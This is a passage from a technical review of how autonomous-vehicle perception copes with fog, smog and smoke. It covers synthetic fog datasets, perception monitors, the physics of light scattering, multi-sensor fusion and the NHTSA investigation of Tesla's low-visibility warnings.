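Exposing a model to rare weather during training requires images of it, and software can supply more of these than cameras can. *FogDrive* (2026) is an artificial driving dataset in which every scene appears in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 m. As in Foggy Cityscapes, the traffic and labels are identical in every version, so researchers can compare removing the fog from an image before detection with training the detector on fog.

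*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* describes separate models trained on artificial fog of different densities. In the heaviest fog, the specialised model raised recall from 7.6% to 23.2%, but still missed more than three-quarters of the objects. A car with several such models would also have to estimate the fog's density to choose between them.

Researchers are also building driving world models, generative models that predict what a car's sensors will record next. *Beyond the Camera* (2026) describes one that forecasts colour, thermal and lidar data in adverse weather. A world model could learn effects that the fog equation omits, such as halos around headlamps. But it learns from recorded drives, which contain little of the rare weather that engineers most need. The fog it generates also needs testing against real fog, since the degradation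 manifold scored 0.99 on artificial fog and 0.77 on one set of real fog.

Engineers can use generated weather to train the monitor, the perception model or both. If the perception model trains on foggy images and learns to handle them, a monitor that still compares every image with clear-air images will raise unnecessary alarms in fog.

### A strange image is not always a failure

Those unnecessary alarms are one reason novelty is only a rough proxy for error. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes that criticism and argues that a monitor should instead flag inputs outside the model's scope, the set of inputs for which its output is correct.

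A classifier tested on brightened CIFAR-10 images correctly classifies 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at double brightness and 37.9% at four times the brightness. Given 100 original images and 100 at double brightness, a perfect novelty detector would flag all the bright ones. It would catch about 20 of the classifier's 26 errors, but it would also reject 80 correct answers and miss the six errors on the original images. If the bright images were at four times the original brightness instead, it would catch about 62 of 68 errors and reject 38 correct answers. The detector is much more useful at the higher brightness, even though it identifies unfamiliar images perfectly in both cases.

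Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector in 54 tests covering new classes, changes in appearance and adversarial attacks. In most tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse with changes in appearance, the category that includes fog. They also compared six real monitors and found that the monitors ranked differently at detecting novelty than at detecting errors, so a benchmark of novelty detection can lead an engineer to choose the wrong monitor.

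In a driving example from Li, Cao and colleagues, three object detectors received the same images. At 63% of the weather settings, at least one detector met the accuracy requirement and at least one did not. A novelty score computed from the images alone would be the same for each detector, so no threshold could be right for all three at those settings.

Becker and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that their score does not directly estimate whether the detector's output is correct, and that the detector still finds some damaged images easy and can fail on clean ones. They present the score as a warning that imaging conditions have changed, partly because engineers rarely have labelled examples of every failure.

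They also tested whether the kinds of damage that their monitor recognises most easily are the ones that harm detection most. Across 24 kinds of damage at five strengths, the rank correlation between the monitor's AUROC and the loss of detection accuracy was 0.85. This is good evidence that the monitor's score responds to damage that harms detection. However, the test compares whole sets of images, so it does not show that the score can pick out the individual foggy images in which the detector misses someone. The score also does not rise reliably with the strength of the damage. For artificial fog, the rank correlation between score and strength was only 0.6, so a car could not safely use the score to decide how much to slow down.

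### Predicting missed people

A monitor can instead learn to predict the detector's failures. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran a YOLOv8 detector on about 64,000 COCO images that contain people. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person, and safe otherwise. They then trained a network to compare the detector's internal features with features from DINO, the general-purpose vision network. A close match indicates that the image is safe.

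On new COCO images, this monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.93. The best novelty detector reached 0.54, close to guessing, because the images were all familiar and the failures had causes other than novelty. The researchers also used the monitor to reject images it classified as unsafe, with a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of safe ones. The object detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% when no images were rejected.

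The failure labels probably account for most of this gain, since a simpler network trained on the same labels and both sets of features reached 83.7%. The labels are coarse, because one missed person in a crowd gets the whole image labeled unsafe.

In bad weather, the advantage was much smaller. On a set of images with rain, snow and fog, the gate raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, while a gate based on nearest neighbours reached 68.3%. On sketches, a novelty detector did better than the failure predictor. The failure predictor was trained on the ways a detector fails in ordinary photographs, such as missing people who are small or partly hidden, so its training included few examples of how a detector fails in fog.

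Artificial fog could supply those examples. Researchers can add fog to labelled images, run the detector on them and record which people it misses, which gives them failure labels without further annotation. Neither Zimmermann and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues tested this combination. Its success would depend on how closely the artificial fog resembles real fog, and a novelty detector would still be useful for conditions that nobody had thought to simulate.

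## Telling smog from fog

Smog is hard to recognise as a new condition because it looks like fog, which appears in a growing share of training data. Smog usually contains smaller particles than fog, which can change the colours in an image. A monitor can use these colour changes only if the camera and the model preserve them.

### Particle size and colour

How a particle scatters light depends on its size relative to the wavelength. Physicists express this as the size parameter

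α = 2πr/λ,

where r is the particle's radius and λ is the wavelength. Fog droplets have radii of about 1 to 20 micrometres and haze particles 0.01 to 1 micrometre, according to Kim, McArthur and Korevaar, in *Comparison of laser beam propagation at 785 nm and 1550 nm*. In green light, a 10-micrometre droplet has a size parameter of 114 and a 0.2-micrometre haze particle has one of 2.3. Above about 50, scattering hardly depends on wavelength, so fog dims all colours almost equally. Haze particles scatter blue light more than red.

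Most smoke particles are smaller than 1 micrometre (*Effects of a nuclear disturbed environment*, 2021). Smog particles range from a few nanometres to several micrometres, and many are classed as PM2.5, meaning they are 2.5 micrometres or less in diameter. When small particles dominate, light from a distant white wall loses more blue than red on its way to the camera, so the wall looks yellowish.

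Fog weakens light mainly by scattering it, while smoke also absorbs a good deal of it, according to *Noise Characterization in Free Space Polarization Modulation Communication Using Simulated Atmospheric Conditions* (2014). Absorbing particles make the veil over distant objects darker than fog would. Nitrogen dioxide, a gas in traffic smog, absorbs blue light and adds a brown tint. Dust grains are often larger than smoke particles, so their tint comes mostly from their minerals. The fog equation can describe all these cases if each colour channel has its own transmission and airlight.

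But the tint is an unreliable clue. A sunset can produce a similar tint, and a camera's automatic white balance may remove it. Smog and fog also mix. Fog droplets form around haze particles when the relative humidity exceeds about 95%. Waymo's *A fog blog* describes San Francisco fog that traps wildfire smoke or pollution and becomes harder to see through.

### Guessing the particles from the visibility

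Engineers who send laser signals between buildings need to know how much light of a given wavelength gets through the air. They rarely know the particle sizes, so they estimate the loss from visibility. The usual formula is

σ = (3.91/V) · (λ/550)^(−q).

Here σ is the attenuation per kilometre, λ is the wavelength in nanometres and V is the visibility in kilometres, defined as the distance at which 2% of the light remains. This definition is slightly stricter than the 5% used earlier. The exponent q describes how strongly the loss depends on wavelength. When q = 0, the loss is the same at every wavelength.

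For visibility below 6 km, the older Kruse model uses q = 0.585 V^(1/3). Kim and colleagues doubted the measurements behind it for thick fog and proposed replacing it with

- q = 0.16V + 0.34 from 1 to 6 km,
- q = V − 0.5 from 0.5 to 1 km,
- q = 0 below 0.5 km.

In clearer air, both models use 1.3 up to 50 km and 1.6 beyond that.

The table gives the share of light that remains after 100 m when visibility is 200 m, almost the same as in the earlier worked example. Blue light has a wavelength of about 450 nm. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, commonly uses infrared light at 905 or 1550 nm.

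| Model | 450 nm | 905 nm | 1550 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruse (q = 0.34) | 12% | 19% | 25% |
| Kim (q = 0) | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Formula fitted to laboratory smoke | – | 18% | 42% |
| Very dense haze of small particles (q = 1.2) | 8% | 34% | 57% |

*Optical Signal Attenuation through Smog in Controlled Laboratory Conditions* (Khalid, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) gives the smoke formula as q = 0.8467λ − 0.5212, with λ in micrometres. The formula does not cover 450 nm. The last row is extrapolated from a calculation by Kim and colleagues for thin continental haze, in which attenuation was 0.034 per kilometre at 785 nm and 0.015 at 1550 nm. The ratio of those two values gives a q of about 1.2.

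The extrapolation shows why Kim's rule can fail. Each particle adds to the total attenuation, so 400 times as many particles of the same sizes would cause 400 times the loss at every wavelength. Visibility would drop from roughly 75 km to under 200 m, but q would not change. Kim's rule calculates q from visibility alone, which works only if particles get larger as visibility falls. Droplets do grow when haze turns into fog, but a fire can add more smoke without making the particles larger.

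Laboratory experiments with smoke support this. In *Analysis of Fog and Smoke Attenuation*, Ijaz, Ghassemlooy and colleagues (2012) sent light through a 6 m chamber filled with either artificial fog or smoke. Dense fog reduced visible light by about 25 decibels and 1550 nm light by about 21, where every 10 decibels is a tenfold reduction. Dense smoke reduced visible light by about 30 decibels but 1550 nm light by only 7. In another experiment, described in *Smoke attenuation in free space optical communication under laboratory controlled conditions*, smoke at a visibility of 185 m attenuated visible light by almost 90 decibels per kilometre and near-infrared light by 43, whereas Kim's rule would give the same value for both.

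The evidence for smog itself is weaker. Khalid and colleagues made artificial smog from nitrogen oxides and organic vapours under ultraviolet lamps. In dense smog they measured attenuation of 125 decibels per kilometre at 780 nm and 112 at 1550 nm. In moderate smog the figures were 105 at 780 nm and 70 at 1550 nm. Higher loss at the shorter wavelength is consistent with small particles, but the study is inconsistent about whether smog attenuates light more than fog does. Its abstract puts the loss in smog at 1.7 times the loss in fog, while its comparison at 185 m visibility gives 74 decibels per kilometre for smog and 102 for fog. Dense smog probably departs from Kim's rule when small particles dominate, but this experiment cannot establish by how much.

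Kim and colleagues wrote that their equation still needed to be tested experimentally. *Beam with Adaptive Divergence Angle in Free-Space Optical Communications for High-Speed Trains* (2018) replaced it with a wavelength-dependent model for visibility below 1 km, but *Adaptive-Optics-Aware Uplink and Downlink Analysis of Ground-to-HAPS FSO Links* (2026) still uses q = 0 below 0.5 km.

### One smoggy image and three designs

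In a hypothetical example, a car's camera photographs a street in brown smog with 200 m visibility, and a pedestrian is 100 m ahead.

Suppose the car has a weather classifier with four labels: clear, rain, snow and fog. In its training images, faint distant objects were a good sign of fog, and the smoggy image has them too. If the raw scores are 4 for fog, 1 for clear, 0.5 for rain and 0 for snow, softmax gives fog 91%, so a monitor that flags low confidence accepts the image. The brown tint has little effect on the scores, because training did not require using the tint to tell the four labels apart.

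A density detector scores how typical an image is of its training data, without assigning a label. Ordinary driving data may include hazy days that nobody labelled. If 10% of the training images are hazy and the threshold flags the least typical 5% of them, the detector must accept at least half of the hazy images. It will also accept smog that resembles those images. If only 1% of the training images were hazy, the same threshold could flag all the hazy ones.

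The tint could help the density detector if the detector's features preserve colour. Suppose the ratio of red to blue light has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the training images, and smog raises the ratio by 0.3. That shift is six standard deviations, which is easy to detect. If the training images also include sunsets and orange street lamps, the standard deviation might be 0.25, and the same shift would be only 1.2 standard deviations.

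The last design uses features from a perception model that has learned to ignore weather. During training, the model receives a clear image and a copy with artificial weather, and its loss includes a penalty for any difference between their features:

loss = (error on labels) + w · ‖z_clear − z_weather‖².

The weight w sets how strongly training suppresses the effect of weather. If the suppression works for fog, a smoggy street probably also has almost the same features as a clear one, so a monitor that uses these features accepts the smog. If the smog hides the pedestrian, the features may match those of an empty street in clear air, and the monitor still gives no warning.

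### When the confusion does harm

When the classifier labels smog as fog, the car may still respond correctly, because it needs to slow down in either one. The other two designs are more dangerous in this example because they treat the smog as normal and trigger no response.

A wrong label does more harm when software uses it to estimate something else. Suppose a car measures attenuation with a 1550 nm laser and converts it to visibility with Kim's rule. In smoke with a true visibility of 200 m, the smoke formula gives an attenuation of 8.6 per kilometre at that wavelength, which Kim's rule converts to a visibility of about 450 m. The car would then overestimate how far its camera can see.

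Distance estimates can fail in a similar way. Some methods infer distance from how pale an object looks in a single image. If such a method uses blue light and assumes fog, but the air contains the dense small-particle haze from the table, it will place a car that is 50 m away at about 64 m. This happens because the blue light from the car has faded more than it would over 50 m of the assumed fog.

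This haze also changes how lights look. With q = 1.2, 100 m of it transmits about 20% of red light at 650 nm, 17% of amber at 590 nm and 12% of green at 520 nm, so a green signal fades over a shorter distance than a red one of the same brightness. A white lamp loses most of its blue light and may look amber. These results are calculated, and testing them would require real signals and cameras because a camera's white balance could reduce the colour error or make it worse.

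Fog and smoke may also call for different fallbacks. Morning fog often clears within hours, so it can make sense for a car to park somewhere safe and wait. Wildfire smoke can last for days, and a car that parks near the fire could put its passengers in danger. Waymo says it has trained its sensors to detect local weather and adjust the car's driving, for example in very thick fog. In smoke, the adjustment should also depend on where the smoke comes from.

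### Images of smoke, dust and polluted air

Smoke produced for research has the advantage of being measurable. Narayanan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth*, covered a test field with fog-oil smoke from US Army generators. Their dataset, A2I2-Haze, contains 1,033 images from a drone and a ground robot, with vehicles, mannequins and traffic barriers as targets. It pairs the smoky images with clear ones and records how much laser light passed through the smoke, from 100% to below 1%.

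That measurement would let researchers compare detectors at the same transmission. However, the lasers used only one red wavelength, 625 nm, so the measurements do not show how the smoke affected colours. Fog oil also differs from the mixture of gases and particles in urban smog.

For *RB-Dust*, Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller (2023) photographed dust on three Bavarian fields during a drought. A tractor pulled a disc harrow while a fixed camera recorded the same view with and without dust. The 200 images are useful for testing software that removes dust, but they show farmland instead of traffic. The team applied methods designed for haze because dust also scatters light, although its physical properties differ from those of haze.

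IDD-AW, an Indian driving dataset from 2024, is closer to what a car needs. It has 5,000 labelled images from rain, fog, low light and snow, each paired with a near-infrared image. It has no smog category. The near-infrared images could still help tell smog from fog, because near-infrared light should penetrate small-particle smog better than visible light does, while fog should weaken both about equally.

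*PM25Vision* (Yang, 2025) used a much larger source, matching public street photographs with readings from air-quality monitoring stations within 5 km. After filtering and balancing, the dataset contained 11,114 images from around 3,261 stations. The best of three networks explained 55% of the variation in the air-quality index. Its average error was 37 points, on a scale where every 50 points up to 200 marks a new level of concern.

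These images could provide smog examples for a novelty test, but their labels are rough because a station reports only one value per day, and the air may have been much cleaner or dirtier when someone took the photograph. Yang describes an earlier study from Hangzhou that estimated pollution from two visual signs, brighter dark areas and lower contrast. Fog also causes both, so a pollution model that relies on them could mistake clean fog for dirty air. *Forecasting and Visualizing Air Quality from Sky Images with Vision-Language Models* (2025) also identifies colour as a useful cue, which might help separate fog from smog.

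### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have fitted a novelty detector to data that include fog and then tested it on smog, smoke or dust. The real-weather tests by Becker and colleagues, for example, cover only fog, snow and rain. A test on smog would need foggy and smoggy images with the same measured visibility, because otherwise the detector could tell them apart by thickness alone.

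The closest experiment tests object detection in simulated aerial images. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained six copies of the DETR detector, one on clear images and one each on images dominated by fog, dust, rain, snow and falling leaves. They tested all six on three sets of images in which several effects could be strong at once. The table shows the F1 scores for three of the detectors.

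| Training images | Same condition | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Training on fog helped with mixed weather almost as much as training on dust did. This suggests that what a detector learns from one kind of obscured view can help it with another. But the foggy training images also contained weak versions of the other effects, including dust, so the result does not show how a detector trained only on fog would handle dust.

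Ngu and colleagues also tested rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian box that overlaps a vehicle. On the first mixed set, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.35 to 0.62. They did not change the fog-trained detector's results, even though its F1 score had fallen from 0.67 to 0.55. The rules check individual boxes and do not score whether the weather is new, so these tests do not answer the question about novelty detection.

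### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Its training data probably include captioned photographs of smog, so it may be able to name a condition missing from a car's own training data. An early example is *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024), which generated written explanations of how a new driving image differed from others, including one that named fog.

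*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* tested how well such models recognise weather, using ten images for each of 12 weather conditions. Llama 4 Maverick identified the condition correctly in 77% of the images, GPT-4o in 72%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 69% and Molmo in 32%. The gap between the first two models is only about six of the 120 images. The study did not count false alarms in this test or report results for smog separately.

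The models also had to choose from a supplied list. If smog is missing from the list, a vision-language model has the same problem as the four-label classifier, however many smog photographs it was trained on. An open question, such as "What is reducing visibility here?", would avoid this, but software would then have to interpret free text.

GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across all 232 road and weather concepts in the study, it was 40% with a plain list and 73% with detailed instructions for five separate "experts". The detailed version used more than 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and required submitting each image five times. That is too slow and expensive for every camera frame, though a check every minute or so might be enough for weather. The researchers consider 73% too low for a car to rely on GPT-4o alone.

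Qi, Li and Barnes (2025), in *SmokeBench*, asked models whether images from fixed cameras in Southern California contained wildfire smoke. GPT-4o recognised smoke in 76% of the smoky images and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 68%, while the open models ranged from 24% to 59%. Plume size affected recognition most. GPT-4o recognised 53% of the smallest plumes and 93% of the largest, but its results varied little with contrast.

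When a car is inside a smoke cloud, the smoke fills the whole image but may still be hard to recognize. A distant plume has a shape and an edge against the sky, while smoke that surrounds the camera may have neither. The percentages also don't measure whether a model can tell smoke from fog, because they cover only images with smoke, and a model that answered "smoke" to every image would score 100%.

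A newer benchmark includes that kind of confusion. In *SAFIRE*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) note that water vapour from firefighting is often mistaken for smoke, and that fire engines or hoses in the picture can help a model tell the two apart. Ten open-model configurations averaged 62% on multiple-choice questions about fire and smoke. Human checkers found only 87% of a sample from the answer key correct, so that average is an imprecise measure of the models' accuracy. The scene categories include house fires, volcanoes and barbecues, but none covers smoke or smog on an ordinary road.

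*WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) found that bad weather also makes vision-language models themselves substantially worse at finding the part of an image that a question refers to. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the strongest models, so current ones may do better on all these tests. But none of the tests measured whether a model can tell smog from fog on a road when visibility is the same.

A humidity sensor could be a cheaper way to tell smog from fog in some cases. If visibility is 200 m and the relative humidity is 40%, the air probably contains smoke, dust or dry smog, because fog needs nearly saturated air. At 97%, pollution is still possible, because the droplets may have formed in smog.

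## Cars with several kinds of sensor in fog

A humidity sensor measures moisture in the air, which a camera cannot record. Many automated cars also carry lidar and radar, which send out light and radio waves respectively and measure the echoes. Fog affects each sensor differently, so comparing their readings might expose a failure that does not show up in the camera's own scores.

### An early test in real fog

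For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove a test car 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The car carried colour cameras, lidar, radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera, which sends out infrared flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This excludes most of the light scattered by nearby fog. The team labelled about 5,500 frames from clear weather, 4,000 from snow or rain, and 1,000 each from light fog and dense fog (visibility below 100 m).

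They trained only on the clear-weather frames, so fog was out-of-distribution for the models. Their network has a separate branch for the colour camera, gated camera, lidar and radar, and the branches exchange features. To decide how much weight each sensor gets in each part of the scene, the network uses the entropy of small patches of 16 × 16 pixels:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i.

Here p_i is the share of pixels in the patch with value i. If a patch's pixels are spread evenly over 64 brightness levels, its entropy is 6 bits. Fog with a transmission of 0.14 reduces these to about nine levels, and the entropy drops to about 3.2 bits. A trained layer turns the entropy into weights between 0 and 1 that multiply the sensor's features. During training, the team also switched sensors off at random and set their entropy to zero, so the network learned to work when some were missing.

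The weighting helped, although entropy is an imperfect measure of reliability: a plain wall in clear air has low entropy, and random noise has high entropy. The table shows average precision for cars at the benchmark's moderate difficulty.

| Sensors | Clear weather | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.6 |
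| All four, combined at the input | 76.6 | 69.2 |
| All four, combined just before the boxes | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| All four, exchanging features | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| All four, exchanging features with entropy weights | 85.6 | 81.5 |

In dense fog, every combination without entropy weights did worse than the colour camera alone. The full network beat the camera by about 3 points, compared with 10 in clear weather. Even its weights did not suppress the lidar enough. Bijelic and colleagues report in their supplement that removing the lidar raised the dense-fog score by about 6%. Removing the gated camera lowered it by about the same amount.

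The camera's steady score may understate how much fog impairs cameras. Foggy roads had less traffic, so fewer cars were hidden behind others. The annotators also worked from the sensor recordings, so a car that fog hid from every sensor got no label and could not count as a miss.

More recent work on the same dataset has focused on distant pedestrians. *SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) combined the same four kinds of sensor and reached an average precision of 34.3 for pedestrians 50 to 80 m away in fog. The best of four camera–lidar methods reached 17.1. These scores are for three-dimensional boxes and a different training split, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

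The extra sensors explain only part of that gain. In daytime tests, a version with all four sensors scored 28.9 for distant pedestrians when only lidar could propose where an object might be. The score rose to 40.2 after the researchers let radar and the gated camera propose objects too and improved how the network combined the sensors. If only lidar can propose objects, the network may never detect a pedestrian that lidar misses, even if another sensor has recorded them.

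### Lidar and radar echoes

Lidar light passes through the fog twice, on its way to the object and back. With β at 0.02 per metre, as in the earlier worked example, 37% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches a camera, but only 14% of a laser pulse remains after the round trip. Droplets also reflect some of the pulse. If their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar can report a point in mid-air.

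Bijelic and colleagues modelled the lidar's greatest range as

d_max = ln[(L + g)/n] / 2β,

where L is the strength of the object's echo in clear air, g is the sensor's gain and n is the weakest signal it can detect. For one Velodyne lidar, they set g to 0.35 and n to 0.05. At 50 m visibility, where β is 0.06, an object with L = 0.5 disappears beyond 24 m and one with L = 0.05 beyond 17 m. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car could stop within those distances from about 38 and 30 km/h. The model agrees with the team's fog-chamber measurements, in which lidar range fell below 25 m once visibility was under 50 m.

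Some of the objects lost in fog may still be present in the raw lidar signal. A typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest echoes from each pulse. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) recorded the full signal in a car park, with machine-made fog in front of vehicles 10 to 20 m away. When fog cut the vehicles' echoes to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, those echoes were among the three strongest on only 34.9% of the rays. Better processing could recover some of the missed echoes, but some rays contained no separate echo from the vehicle.

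The raw signal can also reveal the fog itself. To label it, Ikeda and colleagues looked for stretches of at least 75 cm in which the photon count exceeded

λ + 5√λ,

where λ is the background count. With a background of 4, the threshold is 14. A similar rule in a car would need no training images of fog and would probably react to smoke or dust as well. However, the researchers knew where the solid surfaces were from fog-free recordings of the same scene, which a moving car would not have.

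Fog barely affects car radar, because the radar's waves are about 4 mm long and fog droplets are far smaller. But radar captures only coarse detail. The test car's radar had an angular resolution of 1 degree, or about 1.7 m at a distance of 100 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked car could appear as part of the car. This helps explain why radar alone scored so poorly in the table, even in clear weather.

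### Graded fog in a simulator

*FogDrive*, the simulated dataset with matched clear and foggy scenes, contains about 133,000 frames with camera, lidar and radar data. Its labels include vehicles hidden by fog. The table shows how a camera detector trained on clear images performed.

| Visibility | Precision | Recall | Recall after training on that fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81% | 62% | – |
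| 165 m | 82% | 56% | 64% |
| 100 m | 78% | 44% | 67% |
| 50 m | 69% | 25% | 59% |

Hidden vehicles explain only part of why this result differs from the steady camera score in real fog. After training on dense fog, the detector found 59% of the vehicles at 50 m visibility, which means that many of the vehicles it had previously missed were still detectable.

Adding radar to a camera–lidar detector raised its mean average precision by 0.010 in light fog, 0.013 in moderate fog and 0.008 in dense fog. The gain did not grow steadily as the fog thickened, as it should if radar were making up for what the other sensors lose. The test was weak, though, because the radar faced forwards and covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles, and the simulator did not model how strongly each object reflects radio waves. The radar version also trained for 13 more passes through the data, which could alone explain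 such a small gain.

The benefit was larger in Palladin and colleagues' real data, at least by day. Adding radar to the camera and lidar raised the score for distant pedestrians from 28.6 to 35.0 in daytime, but only from 20.8 to 21.0 at night.

### Disagreement as a warning

If fog blocks a camera's view but not a radar's, the two sensors will report different scenes, and the car can treat the mismatch as a warning. The 2021 survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* describes several monitors based on such mismatches, including one that used lidar to check the label a camera model gave each pixel. This approach suits unforeseen conditions because it compares the sensors with each other rather than with training data.

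But sensors also disagree in ordinary driving. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Pedestrians | 28% | 14% | 21% | 37% |
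| Within 10 m | 71% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30% | 8% | 27% | 35% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19% | 4% | 19% | 58% |

The scenes averaged about 31 labelled objects per frame, and the detectors disagreed on nearly ten of them. An alarm that responded to every disagreement would sound almost constantly. A practical monitor would have to learn the usual rate of disagreement for each distance and type of object, then react when that rate changes.

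It is more dangerous when two sensors miss the same pedestrian, because comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. In this study, the two detectors missed the same 31% of objects, compared with about 21% if their misses had been independent. Small, distant objects are hard for both to detect.

Disagreement between detectors can fall as perception gets worse. Between 30 and 50 m, only one of the two detectors found the object in 35% of cases. Beyond 50 m this fell to 23%, while the share that both missed rose from 35% to 58%. Thick fog could have the same effect much closer to the car, and a monitor that counted disagreements would then rate the scene as more normal than usual. Comparing the sensor data with a map could help, because it would show when both sensors had missed a known building.

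Disagreement between sensors also does not always show which one is faulty. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about deliberate attacks, in which a corrupted sensor can still report high confidence. The design it proposes also checks whether each sensor's output is consistent over time.

Another option is to train a network to score each sensor's reliability. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) notes that such scores may respond only weakly to a colour shift, because the network's features hardly change. Smog can tint an image similarly. The paper recommends a separate health signal or a fallback policy for a complete sensor outage.

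### Whether more sensors add ambiguity

Some engineers argue that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar shows an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice means the car brakes unnecessarily or hits the obstacle. These engineers think it is better to perfect one kind of sensor. Tesla took this approach when it removed radar from its cars.

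The results from Bijelic and colleagues partly support the argument, since simple combinations of sensors did worse than the camera alone in dense fog. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found that adding a camera to a lidar–radar detector could also make it worse in real bad weather, which sometimes blocked the camera. The table gives average precision for cars seen from above.

| Detector | Clear camera view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
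|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Camera added | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| Camera added, with reliability weights | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

The blocked camera lowered accuracy, but weighting each part of its image by reliability removed the loss. Without weights, the network's overall score was 78.6. The score fell to 76.4 when the network learned the weights only from its detection errors, and rose to 82.0 when training included labels for clear and fully blocked images. The training data therefore included the kind of failure the network had to handle, which would not be true of an unforeseen condition.

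Probability theory shows why a conflict need not be a deadlock. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* combines sensors with Bayes' rule:

odds of a pedestrian = prior odds × (likelihood ratio for sensor 1) × (likelihood ratio for sensor 2).

Each likelihood ratio compares how probable the sensor's output is with and without a pedestrian present. Suppose the prior odds are even and a radar detection has a ratio of 6, but the camera detects nothing. When there is no pedestrian, the camera detects nothing 95% of the time. In clear air it misses 10% of pedestrians, so its ratio is 0.10/0.95, and the combined probability of a pedestrian is 39%. In fog it misses 80%, and the probability rises to 83%. The same conflict should therefore lead to different decisions, and the car can make the right one if it knows how badly fog affects each sensor. Without the radar, the probability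 in fog would be 46%, close to the prior 50%, so the camera's failure to detect anyone would be almost no evidence.

The method estimates these effects from the part of the camera image around each possible pedestrian. In tests with artificial fog at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m, it reached an average precision of 56%, a relative improvement of 14% over combining the sensors with fixed rules. But it assumes that the sensors' errors are independent once conditions are known. In Cao and colleagues' data, both detectors missed the same object more often than independence would predict, even within a single distance band. The method was also trained on foggy images, so its estimates of the camera's reliability could be wrong in smog.

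The ambiguity argument therefore holds for systems that give each sensor a fixed weight. It is a weaker argument for removing a sensor, because removing the radar also removes the evidence that the camera has missed something.

### Waymo's fog measurements and the 2023 stop

In 2021, Waymo described its approach to San Francisco fog. The company measures fog by meteorological optical range, a standard measure of visibility in metres. It describes 500 m as very foggy, while a street at 1,300 m does not look foggy. Some of its cars carried small weather stations that collected data on droplet density. Waymo used what it learned in the weather-detection training mentioned earlier, which covered all the sensors together. The car can then estimate the fog around it, which is more useful than a city-wide forecast when fog is patchy.

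Waymo gave no error rates for these estimates. A direct measurement of visibility would have an advantage over a trained weather detector in unfamiliar conditions such as smoke or dust, which also shorten the optical range. But the measurement would not show whether the perception software could still find pedestrians at that range.

One morning in 2023, several Waymo test vehicles stopped in dense fog in San Francisco, as The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Briefly Sidelines Test Vehicles Due to Fog* reported. They moved on soon after, when visibility improved. The company told Reuters that it planned software updates "to improve our fog and parking performance".

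The mention of parking suggests that where the cars stopped was part of the problem. A car that recognises dense fog still has to find a safe place to wait, using sensors that the fog has weakened. It would have more options if it slowed down and looked for a parking place while visibility was still falling, which requires a warning well before perception fails.

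## The US investigation of Tesla's low-visibility warnings

A car that relies on a person as its fallback also needs to detect bad visibility early enough for that person to react. Since 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) gives drivers enough time. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary.

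Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. During that change, the company introduced a degradation detection system meant to detect when the cameras are no longer working well enough and alert the driver. Because the system has no radar or lidar to check the cameras against, it has to detect problems mainly from the images.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

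NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each crash happened after a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. Sun glare, fog and airborne dust were among the causes of the poor visibility, but the agency did not say which condition was present in each crash. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The fatal crash involved a Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

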